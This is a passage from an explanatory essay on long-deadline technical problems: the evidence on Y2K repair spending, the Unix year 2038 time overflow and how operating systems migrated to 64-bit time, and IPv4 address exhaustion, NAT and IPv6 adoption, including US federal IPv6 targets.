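| United States | $34 billion | 172 million | about $195 |
| Italy | $2.5 billion | 26 million | $97 |
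| Venezuela | $100 million | 2.6 million | $38 |

Across 50 countries the figure ranged from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria. The center used these figures against critics who said that countries had spent vastly different amounts for the same result. Italy had spent about half as much per line as the United States, so it had not ignored the problem.

The table probably makes the two countries look more alike than they were, because it covers only 1999. American organizations had already been spending heavily for years. IDC estimated their total spending at $134 billion, or about $780 per line. If Italy spent nothing before 1999, the United States outspent it by eight to one overall, so the true ratio is probably between two to one and eight to one. But a dollar bought far more repair in 1999 than in 1996.

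Other evidence suggests that Italy did a fair amount to prepare. Robin Guenier (2000), in *Y2K aftermath*, wrote that Italian and Spanish corporations "certainly didn't ignore Y2K", even though their governments were less publicly active. Guenier ran Taskforce 2000, the British awareness body. Months earlier, it had advised travelers to avoid Italy for five weeks around the new year, so either that warning was too harsh or his later account was too generous.

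Quiggin says that Italy's repairs were "confined to critical systems". That is close to the policy he recommends, which is to repair mission-critical systems vigorously and fix other systems only when they fail. The Italian case is decent evidence that a country could start late, repair the systems that mattered most and leave the rest alone. It provides very little evidence about what would have happened if Italy had not repaired its critical systems either.

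Bulgaria comes closer to real neglect, and it also had no serious disruption. Koskinen's explanation was that developing countries relied less on digital technology and could apply what others had learned (interview with the Office of International Information Programs, 2000). Quiggin argues that less advanced countries should have had more trouble because they ran older systems. Both could be right if a typical Bulgarian computer was more likely to fail but much less depended on it. The Senate committee thought that clock rollbacks and extra staff ready to do the work by hand may also have helped.

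### The comparison nobody made

A useful study would compare organizations that had repaired their software with organizations of the same kind that hadn't, where both groups ran similar software and depended on it equally. Ideally, the repairs would be assigned at random, because organizations with the most to lose usually prepare the most. An independent reviewer would then count failures in both groups for at least a year, including wrong results that the owners hadn't noticed, and compare the cost of those failures with the cost of the repairs.

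In 2000, researchers could have come fairly close to testing whether the repairs were needed by comparing the millions of small American firms that had apparently done nothing with the millions that had prepared. A large company could also have run an unrepaired copy of its payroll program on a spare computer and seen what went wrong. Tests with the clocks set forward showed some of these faults, but seldom produced an estimate of what each would have cost.

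The people best placed to make the comparison had little reason or time to do so. The Senate committee disbanded on 29 February 2000, and the Cooperation Center planned to close the next day. Australia's official account of a program that had supposedly cost A$12 billion ran to 17 pages and did not try to weigh costs against benefits. Quiggin thinks that because almost nobody had opposed the policy, nobody in government wanted to find out that it had cost too much. In *Y2K*, a blog post written 25 years after the event, he says there is still almost no serious peer-reviewed research on the question and that hardly anyone has changed their mind.

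### Three claims about the repairs

People who call the year 2000 problem "real" or "a hoax" often fail to distinguish three claims: that the defect existed, that critical systems needed repair, and that all the spending was justified. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

The defect certainly existed. An earlier report by the Senate committee cited an industry association's finding that about half of major American corporations had already experienced some disruption from it by March 1998. Quiggin doesn't dispute this.

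The claim that critical systems needed repair is also well supported, mostly by tests. In the comments under his blog post, Quiggin accepts that the problem "was a big deal and the remediation effort was a success" for programmers in big organizations with critical systems that relied on correct dates. He and his critics still disagree about which systems were critical. When one of them mentioned errors in capital gains tax calculations, Quiggin replied that these go wrong all the time and that people mostly fix them afterwards. The amount of damage unrepaired systems would have done is much less certain, and even the Cooperation Center wrote that the full extent of the threat "will never be known".

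The claim that all the spending was justified has the weakest support. The Senate committee judged the spending necessary, but it relied on what witnesses had told it in 1998 and early 1999, and it had spent two years urging people to prepare. Thomas concedes that suppliers exaggerated the threat to sell equipment, and that others exaggerated it to draw attention to the problem. Guenier concedes that companies may have spent too much, and writes that he knew of no major organization that scaled its project down as it learned more, as would be expected if managers feared blame more than waste.

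There were reasons to scale down the work, at least for embedded chips. In late 1998 and early 1999, forecasters expected 2 to 3 percent of these chips to fail. By the last quarter of 1999, test results had lowered the forecast to 0.001 percent. Part of the confusion was over the word "failure". The Cooperation Center found that for equipment with embedded chips, it often meant only that a machine recorded the wrong management information but kept working. The Center said too few people had asked whether such failures mattered.

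IDC surveyed 10,000 organizations in 17 countries and estimated that the world had overspent on the year 2000 problem by $66 billion to $76 billion: $40–50 billion on repairs, about $20 billion on contingency planning and $6.5 billion on extra staff over the new year. John Gantz, who led the work, called it a "hype tax". According to Accountancy Age's *World has massively overspent on millennium bug ‘hype tax’, claim researchers*, his team looked at Russia, Bulgaria and Vietnam to judge what would have happened in countries like the United States, Britain and Sweden if they had prepared less.

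Basil Logan, the chairman of New Zealand's Y2K Readiness Commission, called this flawed logic, because those three economies depended much less on technology. Barton's *Y2K 'hype' cost billions say researchers* quotes him comparing complaints made afterwards to saying "I wasted my fire premium because my house didn't burn down". Logan's point about the three countries is serious, and it makes IDC's figure little more than a guess. The fire premium comparison is less convincing, because a homeowner can still pay far too much for insurance. Even if IDC was right, the overspending was less than a quarter of its $320 billion total, whereas Quiggin thinks most of the money was wasted.

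Some of the money that did nothing to prevent failures may still have been useful. *Value Implications of Investments in Information Technology* found that Fortune 1000 companies that spent more on the year 2000 problem were, on average, worth more. The link was strongest in industries that computers were transforming, and the study suggests that companies had used the deadline to install systems that connected them with customers and suppliers in new ways. Another possible explanation is that better-run companies spent more. Either way, the link is weak evidence of whether the old systems would have failed.

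## The year 2038 problem

The next big calendar deadline is 19 January 2038. Unix, an operating system from around 1970, and the many systems modeled on it keep time by counting the seconds since 00:00 Universal Time (UTC) on 1 January 1970. They store this count in a data type called time_t, which for decades was usually a signed 32-bit integer. One bit indicates the sign, leaving 31 for the number, so the largest value is 2^31 − 1, or 2,147,483,647.

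A day has 86,400 seconds, and

2,147,483,647 = 24,855 × 86,400 + 11,647

A signed 32-bit count of seconds from the start of 1 January 1970 UTC reaches its limit at 03:14:07 UTC on 19 January 2038, after 24,855 days, 3 hours, 14 minutes and 7 seconds. One second later, the addition changes the sign bit and the count becomes −2,147,483,648, which a program reads as 20:45:52 UTC on 13 December 1901. Scheduled jobs may then never run, and new files may look older than old ones.

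The 68-year range was generous at the time. Unix, as described in its 1971 manual, counted time in sixtieths of a second, which would have filled 32 bits in under two and a half years, according to *Forward to the Past* (Umbelino, 2026). Umbelino, a researcher at the security company Bitsight, quotes Dennis Ritchie, one of the creators of Unix, as saying of the change to whole seconds, "Let's pick one thing that's not going to overflow for a while."

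Programmers have known about the limit since at least September 1999, when the developers of Boa, a small web server, mentioned it on the page declaring their software ready for 2000. Around 2003, a programmer dealing with security certificates that expired after 2038 asked the maintainer of the main Linux C library to start moving to 64 bits. The programmer later recalled, in a reader comment on *2038* (Corbet, 2017), an article on the Linux news site LWN, that the maintainer refused on the grounds that time_t was never intended for future dates.

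### Why a wider number breaks old programs

The fix is to store the count in 64 bits, which won't overflow for about 292 billion years. This doesn't usually require a new processor, because a 32-bit chip can handle a 64-bit number in two halves.

The number is hard to enlarge because separately written pieces of software have to agree on its size. Suppose a program gets a record from a library, a collection of shared code, and the record contains a file's date followed by its length. The program sets aside four bytes for the date. If somebody rebuilds the library with eight-byte dates but doesn't rebuild the program, the program reads the second half of the date as the length. It may then crash or continue with a nonsensical length. Engineers call this agreement about sizes and positions an application binary interface, or ABI. Changing it means rebuilding the program and the library together,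 which is impossible if nobody has the program's source code any more.

Stored data has the same problem. Time fields that take up four bytes on disks, in databases and in file formats keep that size when the software changes, so either the new program must read the old format or someone must convert the data.

### NetBSD, OpenBSD and Linux

NetBSD, a free descendant of Unix, switched its 32-bit versions to 64-bit time in 2012. Its developers included a compatibility layer so that old programs would still run, although those programs kept the defect. The layer also hid other bugs, such as an assumption in the database program Postgres that a time was the same size as another common type of number. A developer recalled in an exchange with Barrett (2013), *problems with unsigned 32-bit time_t coming up*, that when users rebuilt Postgres on the new system, none of their databases would load.

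OpenBSD, a related system, made the change in May 2014 without a compatibility layer. Its developers audited all of their source code and changed programs from the task scheduler to the games, according to the change list quoted in *OpenBSD 5.5 released!* (McFishy, 2014). OpenBSD's upgrade guide called the change a "flag day", meaning that old programs would not run on the new kernel, the core of the operating system, and new programs would not run on the old one. Users had to remove every add-on program before upgrading and reinstall it afterwards. The guide suggested practicing on a spare machine first.

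Linux developers could not copy this approach. Corbet explains that BSD users can rebuild the whole system from source, whereas many Linux users run compiled programs from elsewhere and expect them to keep working. Linux developers therefore had to fix the kernel first, then the C library that most programs use to reach the kernel, and finally the distributions, the complete systems that people install.

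Arnd Bergmann and Deepa Dinamani did much of the kernel work. By 2017 Bergmann had been working on it for five years, and Dinamani, who had started as an intern, had stayed on. Bergmann's main technique was to delete the 32-bit time types and try to build the kernel, so that each error pointed to a place that still needed fixing. The work after that was mostly manual. Linux 5.6, released in 2020, was the first version to support 64-bit time on 32-bit hardware, according to Hackaday's *The Epochalypse*.

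The C libraries followed in 2020 and 2021, according to *Fixing the year 2038 problem* by the Debian developer Wookey (2023). The larger one, glibc, supports both 32-bit and 64-bit time and lets whoever builds the software choose. That avoided breaking anything, but installing the new library was not enough to fix a program. In July 2022 the maintainers of Gnulib, a collection of code that many programs borrow, tried to speed up the change by making Gnulib select 64-bit time automatically. They ran into problems and reversed this in December.

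### Debian renames 1,200 libraries

Debian is a volunteer-run Linux distribution and the basis of several others, including Ubuntu. Most distributors expected to drop 32-bit machines well before 2038, but Debian's developers thought people would still be using 32-bit ARM processors then, since they are common in small, cheap computers. The problem was hardest for Debian because it ships compiled programs that users upgrade in place.

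A 2020 attempt to rebuild everything broke too much. Wookey later found time_t in 6,429 of Debian's 35,960 source packages, or 18 percent. Most only needed rebuilding, but the libraries whose ABI would change were dangerous. A text search could not reliably find these libraries because other types are built on time_t under different names, so the developers had to compile each library's interface and compare the results. In Debian's *64-bit time_t transition for 32-bit archs* (2023), the proposal that started the final effort, Steve Langasek estimated that about 500 libraries would have to change and 4,900 to 6,200 packages would need rebuilding. About 1,900 interface packages had not yet compiled well enough to check.

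By February 2024 the transition included more than 1,200 libraries. Langasek (2024), in *64-bit time_t transition in progress*, explains that the developers had not shown that all of them were affected. For the libraries that were hardest to check, finding out would have taken much more work than renaming the library and rebuilding whatever used it. The new names stopped old programs from loading the new libraries by mistake. If the team missed an affected library, users might discover the breakage only after the release.

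Debian's developers knowingly repaired more than they needed to, because the extra repairs took less work than finding out which ones were necessary. Some managers may also have made unnecessary repairs before 2000, but from fear of blame.

Ramacher's *Status of the t64 transition* reports that the first core tools with 64-bit time reached Debian's testing version in April 2024, when the remaining time bugs also became serious enough to block a release. Debian 13, released in 2025, uses 64-bit time on every processor type it supports except i386, the 32-bit PC.

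The developers left i386 out on purpose because people mostly use it to run old programs that nobody can rebuild, and a new ABI would have broken them years before the defect would. Debian's *Issues to be aware of for trixie* (Debian 13) tells owners of i386 machines to reinstall the 64-bit version if the hardware allows it, or otherwise retire the machine. Old i386 programs can still run on a 64-bit PC, but they will keep their 32-bit clocks. A draft of the Debian 14 release notes keeps this arrangement.

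Rebuilding doesn't repair every program. If a programmer copied the time into an ordinary 32-bit variable, that variable will still overflow in 2038, and Wookey says Debian's work did not address such faults. In its release notes, Debian tells users of 32-bit ARM machines to rebuild any outside software and check it for "possibly silent data loss". New code can also bring the defect back. According to Hackaday, a programmer in 2022 identified a snippet that was introducing it into new software.

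### Fixes that move the date

Even a 64-bit computer may store 32-bit timestamps on its disks. In a message to kernel developers archived by LKML, Bergmann listed several file systems with this limit, including ext2, some older configurations of ext4, and XFS, which was due to be fixed soon.

File system developers can't always find room for another 32 bits, so some extended the timestamp with the few bits they could spare. Others read the existing 32 bits as an unsigned number, which adds 68 years but rules out dates before 1970.

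| How the time is stored | When it runs out |
| --- | --- |
| Unsigned 32-bit seconds from 1900 (network time protocol) | 2036 |
| Signed 32-bit seconds from 1970 (old time_t) | 2038 |
| Unsigned 32-bit seconds from 1970 | 2106 |
| FAT file system, common on memory cards | 2107 |
| ext4, current format | 2446 |
| XFS, current format | 2486 |
| Signed 64-bit seconds from 1970 | in about 292 billion years |

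Strictly speaking, the fixes that end in 2446 and 2486 are workarounds, but a margin of more than 400 years seems long enough. The 2106 limit deserves a little more concern because it is 80 years away, and the creators of Unix chose a limit that was 68 years away. Bergmann also suggested windowing for the archive of files that Linux unpacks at startup, which would read negative times as dates after 2038.

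Linux traditionally records logins in files whose time fields are too small for dates after 2038, and the developers in charge of the format declined to change it. Debian 13 dropped the commands that read these files and offers replacements that store the records in a different format.

Much of the repair was also a side effect of hardware upgrades. People bought 64-bit processors because they wanted faster machines with more memory, and Linux on those processors already used 64-bit time. Among Debian users who share statistics, 64-bit systems overtook 32-bit ones around October 2012, and Umbelino puts the 32-bit share at about 3 percent today.

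Maintained software is therefore in good shape, more than eleven years before the deadline. In 1988, at a comparable point before 2000, a few financial firms had started work on Y2K but most organizations had not. Corbet (2019), in *Approaching the kernel year-2038 end game*, saw no need to call developers out of retirement in 2037, at least for Linux. The remaining problems are mostly in private software that companies wrote for themselves. The Linux developers can't see or fix this software, and nobody has a reliable count of it.

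### Failures before the deadline

In his 2023 proposal, Langasek mentioned reports of calendar software on 32-bit systems already mishandling future events. He gave no numbers, and well-documented cases are scarce.

The thirty-year mortgage is the usual example of an early failure, but not a very convincing one. Since January 2008, lenders have been signing thirty-year mortgages that end after the deadline. If their software had used a 32-bit count of seconds to date the final payment, they would probably have noticed by now. A reader of Corbet's 2017 article pointed out that lenders have little use for a count of seconds, since they calculate interest using months of different lengths and sometimes a 360-day year.

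A related deadline comes first, on 7 February 2036. The network time protocol (NTP), which computers use to set their clocks over the internet, counts seconds from 1900 in an unsigned 32-bit number that returns to zero on that date. According to SecurityWeek's *The Y2K38 Bug Is a Vulnerability, Not Just a Date Problem*, the systems at risk are those with older versions of the protocol. A computer whose clock is already right to within a few decades can work out that a count near zero means 2036 rather than 1900. A cheap device that loses the date whenever it loses power may be unable to do this, unless its maker built in a sensible starting date. For such devices, the deadline could come almost two years earlier than their owners expect.

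### Devices already in the field

Any device sold since early 2018 with a 20-year working life can still be running in January 2038. Wookey lists cars, televisions, cheap phones and the controllers in buildings and factories among the places where 32-bit computing is still common. Debian's work won't reach most of them directly, because their makers usually build their own systems from source code. Those makers can fix a new product fairly easily by rebuilding everything with 64-bit time, but a product already in use gets the fix only if the maker issues an update and the owner installs it.

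*The looming epochalypse*, a March 2025 security newsletter from Risky Bulletin, points out that many devices cannot receive updates. Some makers have also gone out of business or stopped supporting the model.

Not all of these machines will last until 2038. Bergmann expected today's phones to have failed for other reasons long before then, and was more worried about cars and building systems. In a comment under Corbet's article, a reader reported that 20 percent of vehicles in Australia's 2016 vehicle census had been made before 2000, which gives some support to Bergmann's concern about cars. If the ages of vehicles are similar in January 2038, about a fifth of them will have been made before 2022. The census figure doesn't show how many vehicles have the defect, or whether it would affect the brakes or only the dashboard clock.

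### Changing the clock on purpose

CISA's *Dover Fueling Solutions ProGauge MagLink LX4 Devices* (2025), a September advisory from the US cybersecurity agency, describes a flaw that Umbelino reported in consoles that monitor fuel and water in storage tanks. Consoles that had not been updated could not handle Unix times beyond a certain point, so an attacker who changed a console's clock could cause login errors and put it out of service. The manufacturer had an update ready, and CISA knew of no attacks. In October, GCVE's *CVE-2025-55067* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, credited Umbelino with reporting flaws in another company's tank monitor, the Veeder-Root TLS4B. He describes CVE-2025-55067 as a year 2038 flaw too.

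For a device like this, 19 January 2038 is the latest possible deadline. Many devices accept the time from outside sources without checking it properly, and Umbelino says that his laboratory tests have crashed systems, corrupted logs and locked users out by giving them a false date. Anyone who can set the clock can choose when the failure happens, so an attacker can exploit the defect before its fixed date, much like a weakness in a cipher.

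The clock flaw added little to the risk in the Dover case, because the same advisory described a secret key built into the software and a default password that owners could not change by normal means. Either could give an attacker control of the whole console. A clock flaw matters more in a device that is otherwise well protected but accepts any time it receives.

Umbelino calls the defect a vulnerability because, he says, a bug due in 2038 becomes a ticket that gets lost in a backlog. A vulnerability gets a public number and a severity score, and companies already have procedures for handling those. CISA scored Dover's clock flaw 8.8 out of 10, and the update came more than twelve years before the calendar deadline.

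### How many devices remain

The most recent counts come from Umbelino's January 2026 article for Bitsight. Bitsight sells security services, so it has an interest in raising alarm, but it explains how it got most of its figures.

It sampled about 1.5 million public time servers and could assess roughly 200,000 of them. Almost 60 percent of those, or nearly 120,000, were running 32-bit operating systems. It also found around 500,000 devices running the Boa web server, which nobody has officially maintained since 2005 and which almost always runs on 32-bit systems. It estimated from the ages of Debian web servers that another 76,000 were 32-bit. Between 5,000 and 10,000 tank monitors were exposed to the internet, and Umbelino suspects that most have the defect.

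These figures could overstate or understate the problem. A 32-bit system isn't necessarily defective, because Linux has supported 64-bit time on such hardware since 2020, although a device running Boa is unlikely to have such recent software. The 200,000 time servers that revealed their details may also be older than the rest, so the 60 percent may not hold for all 1.5 million. But an internet scan can't find controllers that are on private networks or not connected at all, which Umbelino thinks may be the majority.

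Umbelino expects the repairs to be a much bigger task than those for the year 2000, partly because there are now more than 30 billion connected devices, compared with about 50 million internet-connected systems in 1999. But the number of devices is a poor measure of danger. Before 2000, tests showed that far fewer embedded chips would fail than forecasters had feared. That is only partly reassuring, because most of those chips did nothing with dates, whereas nearly every Unix-like device counts seconds. SecurityWeek reports that Umbelino has confirmed the defect in cars, routers, printers, alarms, smartwatches and e-book readers. He has not published what share of each type fails, or how often the failure does more than show the wrong date.

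Owners could test for the defect fairly cheaply by setting the clock forward on a spare device, as Chrysler did at its assembly plant in 1997. Deciding who should pay for the repairs is harder. The Epochalypse Project, a volunteer effort founded by Umbelino and another security researcher, Trey Darley, notes that repairs are paid for locally but have global benefits, and that much of the affected code has no particular owner. Auditors and card networks pressed companies to make the year 2000 repairs. Risky Bulletin called for governments to require 64-bit time in new devices and complained that such rules should already exist.

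It is still unclear whether installed devices as a group will be fixed in time. Darley and Umbelino doubt that owners can update or replace all of them by the deadline, and advise finding the critical ones first and making contingency plans for the rest. The tank monitors indicate how long replacement could take where an update isn't possible. Umbelino roughly estimates that replacing 50,000 of them would cost $1 billion to $1.8 billion, or $20,000 to $36,000 each, and take three to six years, because each replacement requires permits, specialist technicians and an inspection. To finish by January 2038, the owners would have to start between 2032 and 2035.

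## The exhaustion of IPv4 addresses

Each packet of data sent over the internet carries two Internet Protocol (IP) addresses, numbers that identify its sender and receiver. Version 4 of the protocol, IPv4, dates from the early 1980s. Its addresses are 32 bits long, so there are only 4.3 billion of them. People usually write an IPv4 address as four numbers between 0 and 255, such as 192.0.2.1.

Around 30 billion devices are now connected to the internet. At the end of 2025, organizations held 3.69 billion IPv4 addresses, according to *IP addresses through 2025* (2026) by APNIC, the registry that distributes addresses in Asia and the Pacific. Engineers long ago reserved most of the remaining 600 million for special purposes.

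### Warnings and stopgaps

Engineers could see the shortage coming by 1990, when the internet was tiny but doubling in size every year. That August, Frank Solensky presented a forecast to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, showing that one important pool of addresses would run out in 1994. Geoff Huston, APNIC's chief scientist, reproduces the forecast in *The IPv6 transition* (APNIC, 2024).

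The pool was shrinking quickly, partly because addresses came in blocks of only three sizes: about 16.8 million, 65,536 or 256. A university with 2,000 computers needed more than 256 addresses, so it would take a block of 65,536 and leave 97 percent of it unused. Huston (2021), in *IPv4 address markets*, quotes a document from December 1994 in which he blamed poor management of the addresses more than their total number.

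The IETF's first stopgap was classless allocation, which allowed many more block sizes, so the same university could now get 2,048 addresses. Regional registries took over distribution and handed out addresses more sparingly. Another stopgap, network address translation (NAT), let many devices share one address. Together these measures postponed the crisis from two years away to at least a decade away.

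Engineers regarded all of this as temporary. The permanent fix was to be a new protocol, IPv6, whose 128-bit format allows about 3.4 × 10^38 addresses. The IETF settled on the approach in 1994 and published a full specification in December 1998. It deliberately changed little except the size of the addresses, so IPv6 was no faster or more secure than IPv4, and its main benefit was to avoid a future shortage.

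The IETF gave much less thought to how everyone would change over. Slides from APNIC (2013) describe two options. One was a flag day like OpenBSD's, on which every network would switch at once. OpenBSD could do this because its developers controlled their whole system, but nobody controls the internet. The other option was to run both protocols side by side, known as dual stack, and retire IPv4 before its addresses ran out. According to *What's going on with IPv6?* (Huston, 2025), nobody in the early 1990s could conceive of this taking more than five years.

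### The pools run out

The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), which manages the central pool of IPv4 addresses, gave its last large blocks to the five regional registries in February 2011. APNIC, the Asia-Pacific registry, used up its general supply that April, and the North American registry ran out in 2015. By the end of 2021, the old system of giving out unused addresses had effectively ended everywhere. IANA still holds 768 addresses because it can't divide them evenly among the five registries.

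Addresses that worked in January 2011 still worked in March, so existing users had little reason to notice the shortage, which affected only people who needed more addresses. The repair, IPv6, was far from complete in 2012, when only about 0.5 percent of users had it.

Some engineers had proposed releasing 268 million addresses that the original plan reserved for "future use". The number of addresses organizations held grew by 168 million in 2011, and at that rate the reserved addresses would have lasted about a year and a half. Much existing equipment would also have needed changes to accept them. The proposals lapsed, probably because engineers thought the same effort would achieve more if put into IPv6.

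### The early adopter's problem

An IPv4 packet has no room for a 128-bit IPv6 address, so a computer that uses only IPv4 can't exchange packets directly with one that uses only IPv6. A provider that adopted IPv6 in 2005 had to pay for equipment and training. It also had to keep running IPv4, because almost everything its customers wanted to reach still used it.

Suppose that adding IPv6 costs a provider $1 million and would save it $3 million if everyone else used IPv6 too. If the saving is proportional to the share of traffic that can use IPv6, the provider breaks even once that share reaches a third. At a share of 1 percent, it saves $30,000 and loses a net $970,000. Every provider is better off waiting, even though each would gain $2 million if they all added IPv6.

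Software makers faced a similar problem. Application developers had little reason to support IPv6 before operating systems did. Operating system makers were waiting for internet providers, which saw no applications that needed it. The operating system makers eventually moved first, but Huston thinks this may have set the transition back by some years. Computers with IPv6 tried to reach each other across IPv4 networks by wrapping IPv6 packets inside IPv4 packets. One automatic method, 6to4, failed in 20 to 30 percent of attempts. A later one, Teredo, failed in about 40 percent, and people partly blamed IPv6 itself for these failures.

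Running IPv4 and IPv6 together had been impractical on 3G mobile networks, but 4G removed the extra cost, and IPv6 use rose from 0.5 percent in 2012 to 17.4 percent at the start of 2018. Reliance Jio, a new Indian mobile operator with no older IPv4 network to protect, deployed IPv6 on a large scale, which prompted the other major Indian providers to follow.

### How sharing removed the deadline

A home router that uses NAT has one public address, while the devices behind it have private addresses that millions of other homes also use. Each packet also carries a port number, which distinguishes one connection from another on the same machine. When a laptop contacts a website, the router replaces the laptop's private address and port with its own public address and a free port, and records the change in a table. The website replies to that port, and the router uses the table to pass the reply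 to the laptop.

Internet providers can do the same for many households at once, which engineers call carrier-grade NAT. Port numbers have 16 bits, so each address has 65,536 ports. If a provider sets aside 1,024 ports for each customer, one address can serve

65,536 ÷ 1,024 = 64 customers

A provider with a million customers then needs 15,625 addresses instead of a million. At $22 each, the average price around the start of 2026, they would cost about $344,000 instead of $22 million.

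Providers can go well beyond 64 because two customers can use the same port at the same time if they are contacting different servers, and customers who are offline don't need any ports. Websites can share addresses too, because a browser now sends the site's name when it sets up a secure connection. In late 2024, the internet had about seven devices for every IPv4 address in use. A year later it had ten, according to APNIC's figures.

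A provider could install NAT and benefit immediately, whatever other providers did. NAT also made IPv6 less valuable. In the earlier example, if NAT cuts the possible saving from $3 million to $900,000, a provider that spends $1 million on IPv6 loses money even if everyone else adopts it.

For most users, sharing addresses through NAT removed the deadline. A program that uses windowing fails when it reaches its cut-off year, but a provider whose shared addresses fill up can buy more or put more customers on each one. APNIC warns that NAT can't absorb growth forever, but nobody can name a date when it will stop working.

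### What the workaround costs

A device behind NAT can start a connection but usually can't receive one it didn't start. That works for web browsing, but it makes it harder to run a server at home or connect two phones directly, so many services send everything through a company's servers instead.

The IETF made this worse by refusing for a long time to standardize NAT, because some members feared that a standard would legitimize it. Manufacturers built it anyway, in many incompatible ways. Programs that need more than a simple connection now have to detect which kind of NAT is in their path.

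Carrier-grade sharing has other drawbacks, some of which readers described in comments under Huston's article. A website that gets a flood of traffic from one address can't easily tell an attacker from a crowd of ordinary customers, so it may block them all or make them solve puzzles to prove they are human. Sharing also makes it harder for investigators to trace activity to one customer.

Organizations that need their own addresses mostly have to buy or rent them. The registries allowed holders to sell addresses in the hope that a market would bring idle ones back into use. APNIC used one broker's records to trace the price:

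| Period | Price per address |
| --- | --- |
| Before 2016 | just under $10 |
| 2019 to mid-2020 | $20–25 |
| End of 2021 | $45–60 |
| End of 2023 | $26–40 |
| Around the start of 2026 | $22 on average, $9 at the lowest |

Prices have fallen especially fast for large blocks, which usually cost less per address. In October 2025, blocks of 65,536 sold for less than $15 an address, about half their price in January, according to CircleID's *IPv4 Address Prices Continue Their Descent, But Demand Remains Resilient*.

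The price of IPv4 addresses fell years after the supply ran out, partly because of Amazon, once the largest buyer, which wanted addresses for its cloud computing customers. APNIC thinks the big data center companies stocked up while prices were rising and then left the market. Amazon's main network was using about 157 million addresses at the end of 2025, almost four times as many as all the organizations in India held. Cloud companies, including Amazon, now pass on some of the cost by charging customers for public IPv4 addresses.

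IPv6 has also reduced demand for IPv4 addresses. Most programs choose IPv6 when both protocols are available, so a provider that adds it needs fewer shared IPv4 addresses. The low price therefore doesn't show that IPv6 was unnecessary.

Regions that came online late bear more of the burden. Organizations in the United States hold 4.67 addresses per resident, and those in India hold 0.03, or one for about 33 people. These figures are approximate because registries often record where the holder has its headquarters rather than where it uses the addresses. The Seychelles, for example, appears to have 68.5 per person. Still, early users clearly got far more addresses, mostly before addresses had a market price, and later users have to share or buy them.

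### IPv6 use in 2026

On 28 March 2026, IPv6 carried more than half of the traffic to Google's services for the first time. Its share was 50.1 percent, up from 46.33 percent a year earlier, according to Shopifreaks' *Google data shows IPv6 carried 50.1% of internet traffic* (2026). In September 2015 the share was just over 8 percent, and York (2015) wrote in *Google Stats Now Showing Over 8% IPv6* that IPv6 was on a trajectory where "it is just going to happen".

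APNIC's own worldwide figure was 42 percent in April 2026. APNIC's *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026) attributes the gap mainly to weighting. APNIC tests users through online advertisements and weights each country by its estimated number of internet users, whereas Google counts the people who use Google. In a comment under the article, Jordi Palet objected that Google can't measure China and that including it might raise the total to 65 or 75 percent. But if APNIC's figure for China, 54 percent at the end of 2025, is roughly correct, including China couldn't raise Google's 50 percent average even to 65.

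IPv6's share of traffic can be much lower than its share of users. Bush (2026) pointed out in *More than half of google traffic is now ipv6* that IPv6 made up only about 10 percent of traffic at a large internet exchange in Seattle. But a lot of video and other popular material doesn't pass through an exchange, because companies like Google keep copies inside providers' own networks. Neither figure is a good measure of the whole internet.

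Countries also differ a great deal:

| Country | IPv4 addresses per person | Users with IPv6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 4.67 | about 50% (October 2025) |
| Germany | 1.51 | over 75% (October 2025) |
| France | 1.26 | over 75% (October 2025) |
| Brazil | 0.36 | 60% (latest report) |
| China | 0.24 | 54% (end of 2025) |
| India | 0.03 | over 77% (October 2025) |

The figure for Brazil comes from Telecompaper's *Brazil achieves milestone as 60% of internet users adopt IPv6*, and those for India, the United States, France and Germany come from HSToday's *If Not Now, When?*. India and the United States fit the idea that a shortage of addresses pushes countries toward IPv6, but France and Germany don't, because they have plenty of addresses per person and their IPv6 adoption is still about level with India's.

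Even where IPv6 is common, most users still need IPv4. In 2024, only 47 percent of the 1,000 most popular websites were reachable over IPv6. CircleID's *IPv6 Growth Remains Concentrated Among Major Infrastructure Providers* reports a more recent count in which over half of website hosts supported it, mostly because of a few large providers. An internet provider that switched off IPv4 without offering translation would cut its customers off from the sites that don't support IPv6. IPv4 exhaustion has therefore been worked around, but the repair is still incomplete fifteen years after the central pool emptied.

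### The US government's targets

A large buyer can reduce the early adopter's problem by adopting IPv6 first and making its suppliers follow. The US government has been trying to do this since 2005. *Completing the Transition to Internet Protocol Version 6 (IPv6)* (Vought, 2020), a memo from the director of the Office of Management and Budget to federal agencies, lists the earlier targets and sets new ones.

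Agencies' first target was to enable IPv6 on their backbone networks by 30 June 2008, which they could do without offering the public anything over IPv6. In February 2012, only 3 of the Commerce Department's 131 internet domains had working IPv6 for all the services they offered, and 103 had made no progress, according to NIST's *Estimating IPv6 & DNSSEC External Service Deployment Status*. NIST, the standards institute that runs the government's IPv6 testing program, is part of the Commerce Department.

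The later targets all fell at the end of a fiscal year, on 30 September:

| Year | Target | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2012 | Public web, mail and name servers use IPv6 | Just under 20% of domains ready at the deadline |
| 2014 | Internal programs that contact public servers use IPv6 | Still unfinished business in the 2020 memo |
| 2023 | 20% of networked equipment uses only IPv6 | Missed by the tax agency |
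| 2024 | 50% uses only IPv6 | The tax agency objected to auditors' advice to meet it |
| 2025 | 80% uses only IPv6 | No agency had announced success by October 2025 |

The 2012 deadline had some effect. The White House enabled IPv6 on its website and 26 other domains three days before the deadline, and the share of ready domains rose by 3 percentage points in the last few days. An official quoted in Route Fifty's *Graded on a curve* (2012) called this good success compared with earlier mandates. Progress afterwards was slow. Nephos6's *OMB 2012 Recap* (April 2013) gives NIST's IPv6 measurements as 28.7 percent for web services and 15.6 percent for mail.

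The tax agency, the IRS, shows how a large organization can miss such a target. *The IRS Is Not Meeting Key Federal Requirements in Its Transition* (2024), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), found that the agency had set up its project team late and left out purchasing and policy staff. The agency should have tested one system using only IPv6 by September 2021. When auditors asked for evidence of the test in November 2023, nobody could find any, and the agency ran the test the next month. It had also reported the wrong number of devices that needed to change.

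The IRS had put much of its effort into a different goal, making 85 percent of its equipment able to use either IPv4 or IPv6 by December 2023. This is a sensible step, but it leaves IPv4 in place. FedScoop reported that the IRS pushed back when the inspector general recommended reaching 50 percent IPv6-only by the end of fiscal 2024.

Others expected to miss the final target too. Robert Sears told agencies on a webinar, "You may not make the 80%," and advised them to document the systems they couldn't convert in time, according to FedScoop. The Defense Department estimated that its transition would cost $558 million from fiscal 2023 to fiscal 2030, according to GAO's *Internet Protocol Version 6*. The 2020 memo exempts national security systems, so the estimate may not match the memo's deadlines exactly, but the department was planning for work well after 2025.

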